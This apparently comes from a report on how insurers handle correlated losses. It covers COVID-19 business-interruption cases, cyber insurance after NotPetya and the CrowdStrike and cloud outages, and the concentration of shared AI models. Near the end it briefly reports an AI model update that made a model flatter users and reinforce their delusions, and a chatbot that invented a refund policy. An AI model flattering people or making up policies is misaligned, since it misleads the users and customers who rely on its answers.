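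The court reached this view by asking what the parties to the contract would reasonably have intended, and did not offer it as a general theory of causation. Both sides knew that infectious diseases spread, so a buyer of disease cover would not expect to lose it because an outbreak had spread too far. The judges also drew on earlier cases about legal costs. In one, from the Federal Court of Australia, a firm of solicitors had defended 39 claims, only three of which were covered by its insurance. The insurer still had to pay costs that served the defence of both the insured and the uninsured claims.

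In *Revisiting Concurrent Causation and Principles in English Insurance Law*, Song disputes the reasoning, arguing that lawyers have long misread two of the leading cases on multiple causes and that the doctrine remains largely theoretical even after the Supreme Court adopted it.

For insurers worried about correlated losses, the most important part of the decision may be that it overruled an earlier case about a New Orleans hotel. A hurricane had damaged the hotel and much of the city, and the insurer successfully argued that it did not owe income the hotel would have lost anyway, because few guests would have come to a wrecked city. Under that rule, an insurer could owe each policyholder less as a disaster grew wider, since a wide enough disaster would have ruined the business even without the insured damage. The UK Supreme Court's press summary, *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch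 Insurance (UK) Ltd and others* (2021), notes that Lord Leggatt had been one of the arbitrators in the hotel case and that Lord Hamblen had upheld their award as a judge. In 2021 the two wrote the judgment that found the earlier decision wrong, which removed this protection for British insurers during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### What small businesses received

The FCA made insurers report their progress and published the results. The last set, in the FCA's *Business interruption insurance test case* (2023), runs to March 6, 2023:

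| | Claims | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 43,027 | |
| Settled and paid in full | 36,904 | £1,406.7 million |
| Unsettled, with an interim payment | 1,074 | £294.9 million |

The average settled claim was about £38,000 and the average interim payment about £275,000, so the claims that took longest were much larger than the rest. The number of accepted claims was only about 12% of the 370,000 policyholders the test case might have affected. Some of the other policyholders had wording that did not cover them, and some presumably had small losses or never claimed. Low policy limits also reduced the total payout. One sample policy, from MS Amlin, paid at most £100,000 for any one loss.

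These figures leave out contracts for large risks and policies with five claims or fewer, so the industry's total cost was higher. One pub company, Stonegate, claimed £845 million, according to *High Court issues further guidance on aggregation and government support* (Modell and Amselem, 2022).

Some small firms are still suing their insurers. In May 2026, pubs, salons and cafés won the main point in a suit against Liberty Mutual over a clause that required the "discovery" of a disease at the premises (Romero, 2026, *Liberty Mutual loses core Covid BI coverage fight in High Court ruling*). The deadline for suing has passed for many businesses, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya in *Insurance and commercial dispute resolution*, so few new claims are likely.

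### One lockdown, how many losses?

Large policyholders had a further problem. Their limits applied to each loss, and the policies grouped together all losses from a single occurrence. Suppose a company owns 40 pubs, each of which loses £500,000, and its policy has a limit of £2.5 million. What the insurer owes depends on what counts as one occurrence:

| Grouping | Number of limits | Insurer pays |
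|---|---|---|
| The whole pandemic | 1 | £2.5 million |
| Three government measures, with equal losses from each | 3 | £7.5 million |
| Each pub separately | 40 | £20 million, the whole loss |

Stonegate's insurers argued that its 760 pubs and restaurants had suffered one loss, for which they had already paid £2.5 million in 2020, according to the New Law Journal. The bakery chain Greggs and the restaurant company Various Eateries had similar disputes. In October 2022 the High Court took a middle position in all three cases, grouping the losses around a small number of government decisions and announcements. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reported that insurers welcomed the rulings because they greatly limited the payout, while the New Law Journal described them as substantially in favour of the policyholders.

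Allianz, the insurer of Various Eateries, appealed and traced the loss to the first human infections in Wuhan. If everything that followed counted as one occurrence, Allianz would owe only one limit of £2.5 million. Stewarts' *Covid-19 business interruption insurance examined again by the Court of Appeal* explains that in January 2024 the judges accepted the Wuhan infections as a single occurrence but found them too remote from the closure of restaurants in Britain. Various Eateries could collect several limits, though not one for each restaurant.

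Some later claimants got more. Insurance Times' *Businesses with multiple premises may have separate limits and sublimits of indemnity* (2025) reports that each company in a group that runs racecourses, golf clubs and hotels won its own £2.5 million limit, and that the Court of Appeal upheld this in February 2025. RPC's *Property and business interruption* summarises a further ruling that year, which found that each site, such as a racecourse or hotel, had its own loss for each relevant measure. A material tightening of restrictions started a new loss, but the renewal of an existing restriction did not.

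The pub company Fuller's and the bowling chain Hollywood Bowl did worse because a court read each of their policies as a single contract covering all premises, with one overall limit, according to Chambers and Partners' *Insurance & Reinsurance 2025* (2025). In July 2026 another judge considered a hotel group's policy with a €10 million sublimit for disease. The insurers argued that this sublimit capped what they could owe all 15 claimants together in a year. Solicitors Journal's *CP Holdings v Generali* (2026) reports that the judge held that the sublimit applied separately to each loss of each listed business, although the group's claims had already failed on another ground.

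These differences come from the wording of individual policies, and nobody had tested most of that wording before 2020. An insurer calculating its accumulation in 2019 could have known every customer's address without knowing whether it had sold a pub company one limit or forty.

### Public money and the insurers' bill

During the closures, the British government's furlough scheme reimbursed employers for much of the wages of staff they kept on but sent home. Business-interruption policies let insurers deduct from a payout any savings in running costs that arise "in consequence" of the insured event. Insurers deducted the furlough money, and hotel and racecourse operators challenged the deductions.

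The policyholders argued that they would have received furlough money even if their own premises had stayed open and nobody within a mile had been infected, so the insured event had not caused the saving. This was the "but for" test again, now used by policyholders instead of insurers. The UK Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in April 2026 in *Gatwick Investment Ltd and others v Liberty Mutual Insurance Europe SE* (2026). The policyholders had cover only because the court had abandoned that test in 2021, and the judges told them that they "cannot have it both ways". The court added that without the scheme the policyholders would have dismissed some staff, which would have reduced their wage costs and so their claims.

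Insurers had deducted about £1 billion of furlough money from claims, according to 3VB's *Supreme Court Judgment in Business Interruption Insurance Appeal* (2026). That saving was substantial compared with the £1.7 billion paid to small businesses, though the two figures may cover different sets of claims. The law firm Irwin Mitchell objects in *Business interruption insurance* that the government surely did not intend a taxpayer-funded emergency scheme to benefit commercial insurers. The deduction is contractually sound, because policyholders would otherwise have recovered the same wages twice. Economically, though, the furlough scheme worked like a backstop for which insurers had paid no premium.

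### Was the pandemic one catastrophe?

Insurers then tried to recover part of what they had paid from their reinsurers. Under excess-of-loss reinsurance, the insurer bears a loss up to a fixed amount and the reinsurer pays the part above it. If that amount applies to each event, the insurer wants to count as few events as possible, so that the combined loss is well above it. A policyholder with a limit for each event wants to count many. An insurer could therefore pay many limits to its customers and recover nothing from its reinsurer because each loss was too small.

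The leading case arose from the closure of children's nurseries from March 20, 2020 until July. Their insurer, Covéa, paid them and claimed on its property catastrophe reinsurance from UnipolSai. According to Stewarts' *Court of Appeal determines Covid-19 pandemic was a catastrophe under reinsurance contract*, the contract covered losses directly occasioned by "one catastrophe" and limited each loss occurrence to 168 consecutive hours, starting whenever Covéa chose. Such clauses stop an insurer from combining weeks of separate storms into one claim.

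UnipolSai argued that the outbreak was not a catastrophe and that, even if it was, only one week of losses counted. The nurseries had been closed for about 15 weeks, so the second argument alone would have removed most of the claim. The Court of Appeal rejected both arguments in September 2024. It held that a catastrophe need not be sudden or cause physical damage, and it upheld a recovery of £69.3 million, according to Law360's *England and Wales Court of Appeal* (2024). HFW's *Reinsurance, catastrophes and hours clauses* explains that the market treats a business-interruption loss as happening on the day of the damage or restriction that starts it, so each nursery's whole loss fell on the day it closed.

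A second dispute shows how much money can depend on the word "event". A syndicate of the American insurer W.R. Berkley at Lloyd's had insured conferences, trade shows and sports fixtures, including Wimbledon. It had 174 losses in England and six American states, and its reinsurance applied above the first $1 million. In the High Court's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited & Ors* (2026), the two sides' positions were as follows:

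| What counts as the "event" | Losses above $1 million | Owed by all reinsurers |
|---|---|---|
| The restrictions in each state or country | All 7 groups | about $177 million |
| Each cancelled conference or fixture | 40 of 174 | about $37.5 million |

The judge ruled for the syndicate in April 2026. He treated the first restriction on large gatherings in each place as the event, and counted most losses there as part of it. Losses from the few organisers who had cancelled before that restriction did not count. The reinsurers that had not already settled, which held a little over half the contract, had to pay about $49.5 million plus $23.8 million in interest, according to 7KBW's *WRBC Corporate Member Limited v AXA XL Syndicate Limited* (2026).

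Insurance Day's *High Court clarifies aggregation of Covid-19 losses at reinsurance level* (2026) observes that English courts have been favouring insurers over reinsurers on how Covid-19 losses are aggregated. In Covéa's case, the reinsurer had in effect given silent cover for a pandemic. The rulings came four to six years after the closures, but insurers need the reinsurance money when their customers claim.

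### The effect on insurers and their wording

The British payments to small businesses were too small to endanger the insurance industry as a whole. They came to £1.7 billion, or about 0.1% of the capital of the world's non-life insurers, which Schanz and colleagues put at $2 trillion. The burden fell on only some 60 insurers, but low limits, furlough money and reinsurance all lightened it. If all 370,000 policyholders had collected the average settlement, the bill would have been about £14 billion, which would have been much harder for those insurers to pay. The British case therefore shows that insurers could pay for a lockdown after selling limited cover to a minority of businesses, but not whether they could have covered every business.

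Insurers and reinsurers responded to the pandemic itself by adding communicable-disease exclusions to their contracts in 2020, before the Supreme Court had ruled and years before Covéa's case reached the Court of Appeal. The test case then confirmed how useful an exclusion is. When an insured cause and one that the policy does not mention combine to produce a loss, the insurer has to pay, but if the policy expressly excludes one of the two causes, the exclusion generally prevails. The judges remarked that insurers who wanted no liability for outbreaks beyond the radius should have written that into their policies.

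An exclusion protects the insurer only if its wording covers the event. In Australia, some policies excluded diseases declared under the Quarantine Act 1908, which Parliament had since replaced with a new biosecurity law. In HDI v Wonkana (2020), the New South Wales Court of Appeal refused to read references to the old Act as references to the new law, so the exclusion did not apply to COVID-19. That removed the insurers' first defence, but a business still had to show that its loss fell within one of its policy's types of cover. A similar wording problem helped the hotel group with the €10 million sublimit. Its 2018 policy excluded "atypical pneumonia", and CPB Law's *Reinsurance Round-Up* (2026) reports that the judge gave the phrase its established clinical meaning, which did not include COVID-19.

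But the group needed its 2019 policy, which both sides agreed excluded losses from COVID-19. Its lawyers argued that the insurers had promised at renewal to preserve the previous year's broader cover. The judge found that the insurers had shown only a willingness "in principle" to do so, and in June 2026 he dismissed the whole claim, worth about €160 million, according to Brick Court Chambers in *Commercial Court refuses to rectify policy in EUR 160m Covid-19 hotel claim* (2026).

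## 2017–2026: How insurers handled failures of shared software

Shared software is a closer precedent for AI models than a virus is, because thousands of firms with nothing else in common can run the same program. Insurers first paid heavily for a shared software failure in 2017, mostly under policies that did not mention cyberattacks. They then moved the risk out of ordinary policies and into separate cyber insurance, which now brings in about $15 billion a year in premiums. Cyber insurance has survived every shared failure since then, but it has covered only a small part of the losses.

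### NotPetya, 2017

On June 27, 2017, the NotPetya malware began to spread through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax data to the government. Attackers had broken into the vendor's update system, so customers' own servers fetched the infected version. Merck, an American drug company, had one such server in Ukraine. According to a New Jersey appeals court in *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), the malware infected about 10,000 of Merck's machines in 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in the end. NotPetya reached at least 64 countries.

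*Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?* (2019), by the catastrophe-loss data firm Verisk, estimates that the 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost $10 billion, of which over $3 billion was insured. About 85% of the insured loss fell on property policies that gave only silent cover, meaning they neither explicitly included nor excluded cyber losses. *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber* (Evans, 2018) attributes roughly 90% to silent cover of all kinds. Insurers had presumably charged little or nothing for most of the risk.

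Although NotPetya struck hundreds of organisations, two claims made up more than 80% of the insured loss. Verisk compares the rest of the insured loss to that from a nasty hailstorm in a single state. WannaCry, another malware outbreak in 2017, cost the world about $4 billion but insurers only $50 million to $60 million. Verisk says insurers lost more from NotPetya because it hit larger companies, whose property insurance included business-interruption cover.

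### Merck and the war exclusion

Merck had 26 all-risk property policies, with total limits of $1.75 billion above a $150 million deductible. The policies defined physical loss to include the "destruction, distortion or corruption" of data and software, so Merck avoided the problem of showing physical loss that later defeated most restaurants' claims. Because of that definition, "silent" describes these policies only loosely.

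The insurers relied instead on an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. Their consultant had concluded that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The insurers argued that "hostile" covers anything a government does out of ill will. In May 2023 the appeals court rejected this reading. It held that the exclusion requires military action and does not apply to an attack on a civilian accounting vendor and its customers. The trial judge had also noted that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming more common but had not changed the exclusion's wording.

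By then many of the insurers had settled, and about $699 million of the cover remained in dispute. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reports that the terms are confidential. The appeals court had declined to say which cyberattacks would count as war, so insurers who wanted a clear answer had to write it into their policies.

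### Lloyd's makes insurers choose

Lloyd's of London had already told its underwriters to stop giving silent cover. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required every policy either to exclude cyber losses or to give affirmative cover, which names the cause of loss and explicitly insures it. The rule applied to property policies from January 1, 2020, and was to extend to liability insurance and reinsurance in 2020 and 2021. It applied to accidents as well as attacks. If local law prevented an underwriter from changing a policy's wording, the underwriter had to assume that the policy covered cyber losses when adding up its exposure.

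The virus exclusion of 2006 also removed silent cover, but ISO offered insurers only an exclusion and told regulators that no cover was being lost. Lloyd's let its underwriters choose whether to exclude cyber losses or expressly cover them, and customers could see the choice in their policies. A firm whose new property policy excluded cyber losses could see that it needed separate cover, which insurers were already selling.

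Customers also had a reason to buy cyber insurance even if no shared failure ever happened, because criminals attack individual firms every week. Pandemic insurance had no such everyday use, which may be why PathogenRX found almost no buyers while the cyber market grew. Global cyber premiums rose from $6.5 billion in 2021 to $13.9 billion in 2022, after a wave of ransomware claims pushed up prices. NAIC's *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) puts the 2024 total at nearly $15 billion.

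In August 2022 Lloyd's turned to state-backed attacks, which it feared might be designed to disrupt whole countries. It required separate cyber policies to address them, and Turk (2024), in *State backed cyber attack wordings*, sorts the resulting clauses into seven types. The first four show the range:

| Clause | State-backed attack as part of a war | Other state-backed attack |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Excluded | Excluded |
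| Type 2 | Excluded | Excluded if it significantly impairs a state |
| Type 3 | Excluded | As Type 2, but losses outside the impaired state stay covered |
| Type 4 | Excluded only inside the warring states | As Type 3 |

Suppose another NotPetya significantly impaired Ukraine, and everyone agreed that Russia was responsible but that the attack was not part of a war. An American factory that the malware also hit would be covered under a Type 3 clause but not under Type 1 or Type 2. Lloyd's has banned Type 4 clauses since January 2025, and underwriters that want to insure attacks during a conventional war must do so through a clear, separate grant of cover.

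These clauses exclude losses from state-backed attacks, which are only one source of correlated loss. Lloyd's acknowledged that systemic risk does not come only from states. For example, the clauses do not exclude customers' losses when a vendor accidentally ships a faulty update.

### What a cyber policy pays after an outage

Other terms limit what insurers owe for accidents. *A Closer Look* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, reports that business-interruption cover in a cyber policy starts only after a waiting period, typically 4 to 12 hours. Suppose a retailer loses $200,000 an hour during a ten-hour outage, and its policy pays only for the hours after the wait. The retailer collects $400,000 of its $2 million loss if the wait is eight hours, and nothing if it is twelve.

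The policy must also cover accidental breakdowns, which insurers call system failure. Some policies cover only malicious attacks, and those that include system failure may put a sublimit on it. Infrastructure exclusions remove coverage for losses from failures of services such as electricity and telecommunications.

Restrictions aimed openly at widespread events are less common. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* reports that cyber policies generally contain few of them because insurers hesitate to narrow their terms in a competitive market. Competition had the opposite effect after 2006, when it helped to spread virus exclusions. Buyers of cyber insurance are paying specifically for cyber cover and would notice if part of it were removed.

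A waiting period acts partly as an exclusion for shared failures. The average ransomware event lasts 25 days, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026), which summarises a report by the broker Willis. A 12-hour waiting period hardly reduces a claim of that length. But a vendor under pressure from thousands of customers usually restores service within hours, so the same waiting period can eliminate most claims from a shared outage. Coalition, which sells cyber insurance, credits the industry with "thoughtfully designing coverage to avoid large systemic risk aggregation".

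This protection would not help an insurer much if a shared AI model kept running but gave wrong answers for a week. The insurer would have no outage to measure, and many of the claims would come from the customers' own clients, under liability policies.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a routine update for Falcon, its program for detecting attacks on computers. The update supplied 21 input fields to software that expected 20, as Actuarial Review explains, and Windows machines around the world crashed. CrowdStrike released a fix within about an hour, but many businesses took much longer to recover. Airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over several days.

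Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) estimates that the crash disrupted 124 of the 499 largest American companies other than Microsoft, including all six airlines. It puts their direct losses at $5.4 billion, with health care companies losing the most. Parametrix, which sells insurance against such outages, expected insurers to pay $0.54 billion to $1.08 billion of this. It based that range on a ratio of 10% to 20% from past studies, not on actual claims.

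Others estimated the cost with their own models:

| Source | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured losses worldwide |
| CyberCube | $372 million to $1.4 billion | Insured losses worldwide, without CrowdStrike's own insurance |
| Coalition | $270 million to $960 million | Losses of insured American firms, before limits on cover |
| Guidewire | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic losses |

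Estimates of the underlying loss vary more than estimates of the insured loss, which are fairly close. Parametrix puts the losses of the Fortune 500 alone well above Guidewire's figure for the whole event. It also says that most of the Fortune 500 buy cyber insurance, which is hard to reconcile with Coalition's estimate that all insured American firms lost less than $1 billion. If Guidewire is right about the economic loss and Guy Carpenter about the insured loss, insurers paid roughly a third of the economic loss rather than a tenth. But Gorelick (2024) reported that Guy Carpenter and CyberCube both expected the vast majority of the damage to be uninsured.

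Waiting periods explain part of the gap, because many firms restarted their machines before cover began. Large companies also tend to have high deductibles and low limits relative to what an outage can cost them. Parametrix's figures imply an average loss of about $44 million per affected company. Some firms had no cyber insurance, or had policies that did not cover accidents.

Insurers also benefited because the failure reached few companies. CrowdStrike had only about 24,000 customers, though these included nearly 60% of the Fortune 500, and Guy Carpenter estimated that the crash affected less than 1% of the world's companies with cyber insurance. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect had been negligible, but called the event a "close call".

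### Two cloud outages

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to a large share of the world's online businesses. On October 20, 2025, a fault in its largest American region severely disrupted service for about two and a half hours and caused patchier problems for another seven and a half. Parametrix put the cost to American companies at $500 million to $650 million, according to Insurance Edge's *Parametrix Estimates AWS Outage Costs* (2025). Insurance Journal's *CyberCube* (2025) puts insured losses worldwide at $38 million to $581 million, and probably about $40 million. A $40 million insured loss would be 6% to 8% of Parametrix's estimate, and a smaller share of the worldwide loss.

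The length of the waiting period affects how many firms can claim after an outage. Zywave (2025) cites a Moody's analysis of more than 570 service providers that relied on AWS. Of these, 59% were running again within eight hours and 79% within twelve. An eight-hour waiting period would therefore have left about 41% of the firms with a possible claim, and a twelve-hour period about 21%. Some of those firms would have had little to claim, because an outage doesn't always reduce revenue.

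Microsoft's email service then failed for 23 hours and 50 minutes on November 12–13, 2026, longer than the usual waiting periods. Hinton (2026), in *Microsoft's Email Outage Outlasted Common Waiting Periods*, traces the failure to a defective fix for Microsoft's network gateways, more than 80% of which stopped responding at the worst point. Policyholders must still prove they lost income, which may be difficult if their staff could telephone customers or answer them a day late. Recamara (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage loss estimates range from minimal to $700 million*, points out that their policy must also cover accidents.

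Early estimates of the insured loss from the Microsoft outage range from $100 million to $700 million (Howard, 2026, *Insurance Loss Estimates for Microsoft Outage Range From $100M to $700M*). Even the top of that range is under 5% of a year's global cyber premium. Insurers may pay more or less than these estimates, because the claims process has barely begun.

### Estimating a much larger failure

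All of these outages were far smaller than the events for which cyber insurers are supposed to hold capital. Insurers estimate what they might owe in such events with accumulation models, which combine data on the technology their customers depend on with a catalogue of imagined disasters.

Guy Carpenter's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage shows how such a model works. The analysts looked for comparable events in existing catalogues and noted how the outage differed in length, cause and reach. They adjusted the number of affected firms using the market shares of Falcon and the relevant versions of Windows. They counted only business-interruption losses, because an accident does not lead to ransom demands or notices to customers about stolen data. They then ran the calculation at several levels of severity.

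The method requires a suitable event in the catalogue, and some models contained only malicious events. The models also differ more on moderate events than on extreme ones. Guy Carpenter calls the moderate events "Kitty Cats" and counts five between May 2023 and the summer of 2024. It estimates that several such events in one contract year could together cost insurers more than 10% of their premium.

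CyberCube reported in July 2024 that a 1-in-200-year cyber loss could reach 234% of yearly premium. Thirty of the 40 largest American and European cyber insurers use the model behind this figure. On $15 billion of premium, the loss would be about $35 billion, less than 2% of the capital of the world's non-life insurers. The industry as a whole could pay that, but some companies that specialise in cyber insurance might fail.

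The imaginary pool of 10,000 policies would lose about seven times its premium in a 1-in-200-year event. Cyber insurers' modelled loss is much smaller, partly because it includes only what they would owe after waiting periods, sublimits and exclusions. Their figure also depends on the accuracy of the catalogue of simulated events, since no real event has caused a loss near that size.

Insurers have passed some of the extreme risk to investors through cyber catastrophe bonds. Willard (2026), in *Microsoft 365 outage losses expected well-below cyber cat bond attachments*, reports projected losses of $100 million to $1 billion from the November outage, far below the level at which investors in these bonds start to lose money. The bonds therefore add capital for very large shared failures, but not for the smaller ones that have happened every year or so.

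### Did the market adapt, or leave the losses with customers?

Insurers have paid very different shares of the losses from different events:

| Event | Estimated economic loss | Estimated insured loss | Insured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | $50–60 million | about 1% |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | over $3 billion | about 30% |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | $5.4 billion (Fortune 500 only) | $0.54–1.08 billion | 10–20%, by assumption |
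| AWS, 2025 | $500–650 million (US firms only) | about $40 million | 6–8% |

The market has adapted well by several measures. Insurers found a risk they had not priced, moved it into policies that name it, and kept selling those policies through a series of shared failures. They are still adding products, and in August 2026 AIG began selling parametric cover for cloud outages with Parametrix (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). According to the Willis report, insurance covers a large majority of cyber losses.

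NotPetya has the highest insured share in the table, although insurers had mostly not meant to cover it. Since insurers began to define their cyber cover deliberately, customers have borne most of the loss from shared outages. The comparison is imperfect because NotPetya destroyed data, while the later failures were accidents that vendors could reverse. But such accidents tend to go uninsured because policies have waiting periods and system-failure cover is optional.

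The Willis report's conclusion does not contradict this. Its ransomware findings cover incidents that policyholders reported to insurers, and attacks on a firm's own systems account for 95% of the cost of those incidents. Insurance can cover most of insured firms' losses from individual attacks but little of all firms' losses from a shared outage. *Cyber Losses Run Up To 140 Times The Top Insurance Claims* (Hinton, 2026) reports a much gloomier finding by Cyberwrite, which sells risk models to insurers and recommends higher limits. Cyberwrite compared 26 well-documented incidents with a benchmark drawn from 69,683 claims. Well-documented incidents are likely to be unusually large, so the factor of 140 shows how bad a loss can get rather than how underinsured a typical firm is.

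Leaving losses with customers can be reasonable when the customers are large and the outage is short. The average Fortune 500 company has yearly revenue of about $36 billion, so a $44 million loss from the CrowdStrike outage was roughly 0.1% of that. Small firms have less room for such losses, and a failure that lasted for weeks would be harder for any company to absorb. Insurers have stayed in business through shared software failures that lasted hours by covering little of the damage. They have not yet had to pay for a failure that outlasts the waiting periods in thousands of firms' policies.

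### The proposal for federal cyber reinsurance

The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, argues in *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation of the Cyber Insurance Market* (2025) that private insurers will not be able to cover a large failure of shared software on their own. Three operating systems run most desktop and laptop computers, and three companies dominate cloud computing, so one failure could lead to claims from many policyholders at once. Insurers and reinsurers both need costly extra capital to cover that risk. The government cannot diversify the risk either, but it can absorb a far larger loss and recover the money later.

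FDD would have Congress create a programme with these parts:

- **Trigger.** The government would pay only after a single incident caused very large claims across the market. FDD suggests half of a year's premium as one possible level, with a board of experts to decide which claims belong to the incident.
- **Sharing.** Each insurer would bear losses up to a set amount and a small share of the rest. FDD offers the terrorism programme's figures as a starting point.
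- **Cap.** The programme would not be meant for incidents of $50 billion or more, which would need a response of their own.
- **Recoupment.** A surcharge on policies would repay the government afterwards.
- **Data.** Insurers would have to share anonymised claims data.

The programme would cover only what cyber insurers already cover, and war would stay excluded. FDD wants to keep that exclusion narrow. It follows Bateman (2020), who proposes in *War, Terrorism, and Catastrophe in Cyber Insurance* to limit the exclusion to major combat between states within a clear geographic boundary. FDD would rather create a separate programme than extend the terrorism one, because most cyber incidents are not terrorism.

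American cyber premiums were $9.14 billion in 2024, so a trigger set at half of premiums would be about $4.6 billion. Even the worldwide insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage was far below that. If a 1-in-200-year event cost American insurers 234% of premiums, they would owe $21.4 billion. Under the terrorism programme's current terms, they would bear about $5.7 billion and the government about $15.7 billion.

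FDD's claim that the plan poses no risk to taxpayers depends on the surcharge. A 10% surcharge on current American cyber premiums would raise about $0.9 billion a year, so recovering $15.7 billion would take about 17 years, before interest. A higher surcharge would recover the money faster but might drive customers away, unless Congress spread it over other kinds of insurance.

The proposal would also help insurers more than the firms that went unpaid after CrowdStrike. It leaves waiting periods and limits unchanged and relies on cheaper capital to lead insurers to offer more coverage. FDD points to the gap between the annual cost of malicious cyber activity to the American economy, which the White House put at $57 billion to $109 billion for 2016, and insurance claims of about $3 billion in 2023. Accumulation is only one cause of that gap, since FDD also says that customers find the policies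 unattractive and that few business partners require them.

Private capacity has kept growing, which weakens the case for acting now. Global premiums rose 7% in 2024. American premiums fell 7%, but the number of policies hardly changed, which suggests that prices fell rather than that insurers withdrew. In a submission to the Treasury, FDD (2026) accepts that cyber insurance is "an active, growing market", unlike terrorism insurance in 2002, but argues that AI tools that find software flaws are making accumulation worse, because attackers could use one newly found flaw against thousands of firms at once.

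Growth in premiums is weak evidence that insurers could cover the losses from such an attack. Most of the premium goes towards ordinary claims, and each new policy adds to the total that insurers could owe from a single event.

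## 2023–2026: How far failures of shared AI models strike together

Concerns about correlated AI losses usually start with how few companies supply the models. Trout and colleagues write that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of deployments, so a defect at any one of them could reach thousands of policyholders. CSIS, a Washington research institute, likewise warns in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) that one model's failure could cause thousands of losses at unrelated firms. But whether a provider's customers would all lose money together depends on how the model fails, what each firm uses it for, and whether the firm notices in time to switch. So far, nobody has documented a mass insured loss from a shared AI model.

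### What the 80% figure measures

The figure comes from a market estimate by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that invests in Anthropic. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 500 decision-makers at American companies and asked what share of their AI work ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the results with published financial figures. Anthropic had 40%, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%, for a total of 88%. These are estimated shares of spending, not of companies or deployments. The spending is on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which a company's software sends requests to a model.

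Spending has become more concentrated since then. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55% of spending, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, for a total of 95%. But open-source models, which companies can run on their own machines, account for 19% of usage and only 4% of spending, so the three providers' paid services can have at most 81% of usage. Open-source models also fail differently, because their developer cannot change or switch off a copy that a customer runs. But a flaw in the original stays in every copy until the customer replaces that copy.

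Other counts rank the providers differently. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) is based on payments by American businesses that manage their spending through the company Ramp. *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey in which 162 enterprises named their main platform for running AI agents. For *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, a16z, another venture capital firm, surveyed large companies about their spending on models.

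| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| API spending, 2026 (Menlo Ventures) | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Spending on models (a16z) | not given | about 56% | not given |
| Firms that pay the provider, October 2026 (Kharazian) | 44.8% | 40.6% | not given |
| Main platform for AI agents, August 2026 (Marshall) | 11% | 33% | 24% |

An insurer needs to know how many of its policyholders depend on a model, and spending is a poor guide to that. Kharazian finds that 1% of businesses account for 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses. The median firm spends about $16 per employee a month on AI, compared with about $10,200 for the median firm in the top 1%. A provider could therefore receive most of the spending even if most small policyholders barely depend on it.

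Counts of paying customers have the opposite fault, because they miss firms that depend on a model indirectly. Tully and colleagues found that companies buy 76% of their AI applications ready-made. A dentist whose booking software runs on Claude, Anthropic's model, pays the software company and may not know which model the software uses. Totals for the whole market are even less helpful, because four widely cited figures for 2025 range from $37 billion to $1.478 trillion, according to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*.

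CSIS says that insurers cannot see which models their customers run. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks what share of AI agents rely on the same three providers, which undercuts their own claim about 80% of deployments. The market is clearly concentrated, but nobody knows how exposed any particular insurer is to that concentration.

### How each kind of failure would reach policyholders

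A model's failure can cause losses within minutes or lead to lawsuits years later. The timings in this table are inferred from how each failure works, because none has yet produced many claims.

| Failure | When losses appear | Main losses | Firms hit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | Within hours | Lost income | Users of the service without a working backup |
| Update that changes behaviour | Days to years | Lawsuits and the cost of redoing work | Users of that model for the affected task |
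| Common security flaw | Hours to months after an attack | Repairs, lost income and lawsuits | Firms that attackers reach before the fix |
| Withdrawal or legal restriction | When access ends | Lost income and the cost of switching | Users of the withdrawn model |
| Court ruling that widens liability | Months to years | Lawsuits | Firms under that court's law, whatever their model |

**Outages.** An outage of an AI model resembles the cloud failures that cyber insurers already cover. Customers notice quickly, and the losses mostly stop once service returns. Trout and colleagues say model providers have not yet matched the big cloud companies' low downtime. Models from different providers can also fail together if they run in the same data centres. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply roughly 60% of the cloud computing that AI agents depend on, so a fault at one of them could stop applications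 built on several models.

**Updates.** In 2025 OpenAI changed its GPT-4o model to be more flattering and agreeable. The model kept running throughout, but many users found that it would, for example, reinforce a person's delusions, and OpenAI reversed the change a week later.

An update like this reaches a model's users at about the same time, but the resulting claims may not arrive together. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to honour it. If an update caused thousands of companies' chatbots to make similar promises, some customers would complain the next day and others would sue much later. Reversing the update would prevent new mistakes but would not undo the promises already made.

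Leung and colleagues point out that such a failure, unlike a hurricane, also has no obvious scale of severity. Insurers and reinsurers could argue about when it began and how many events it counted as, as they did over the COVID-19 lockdowns.

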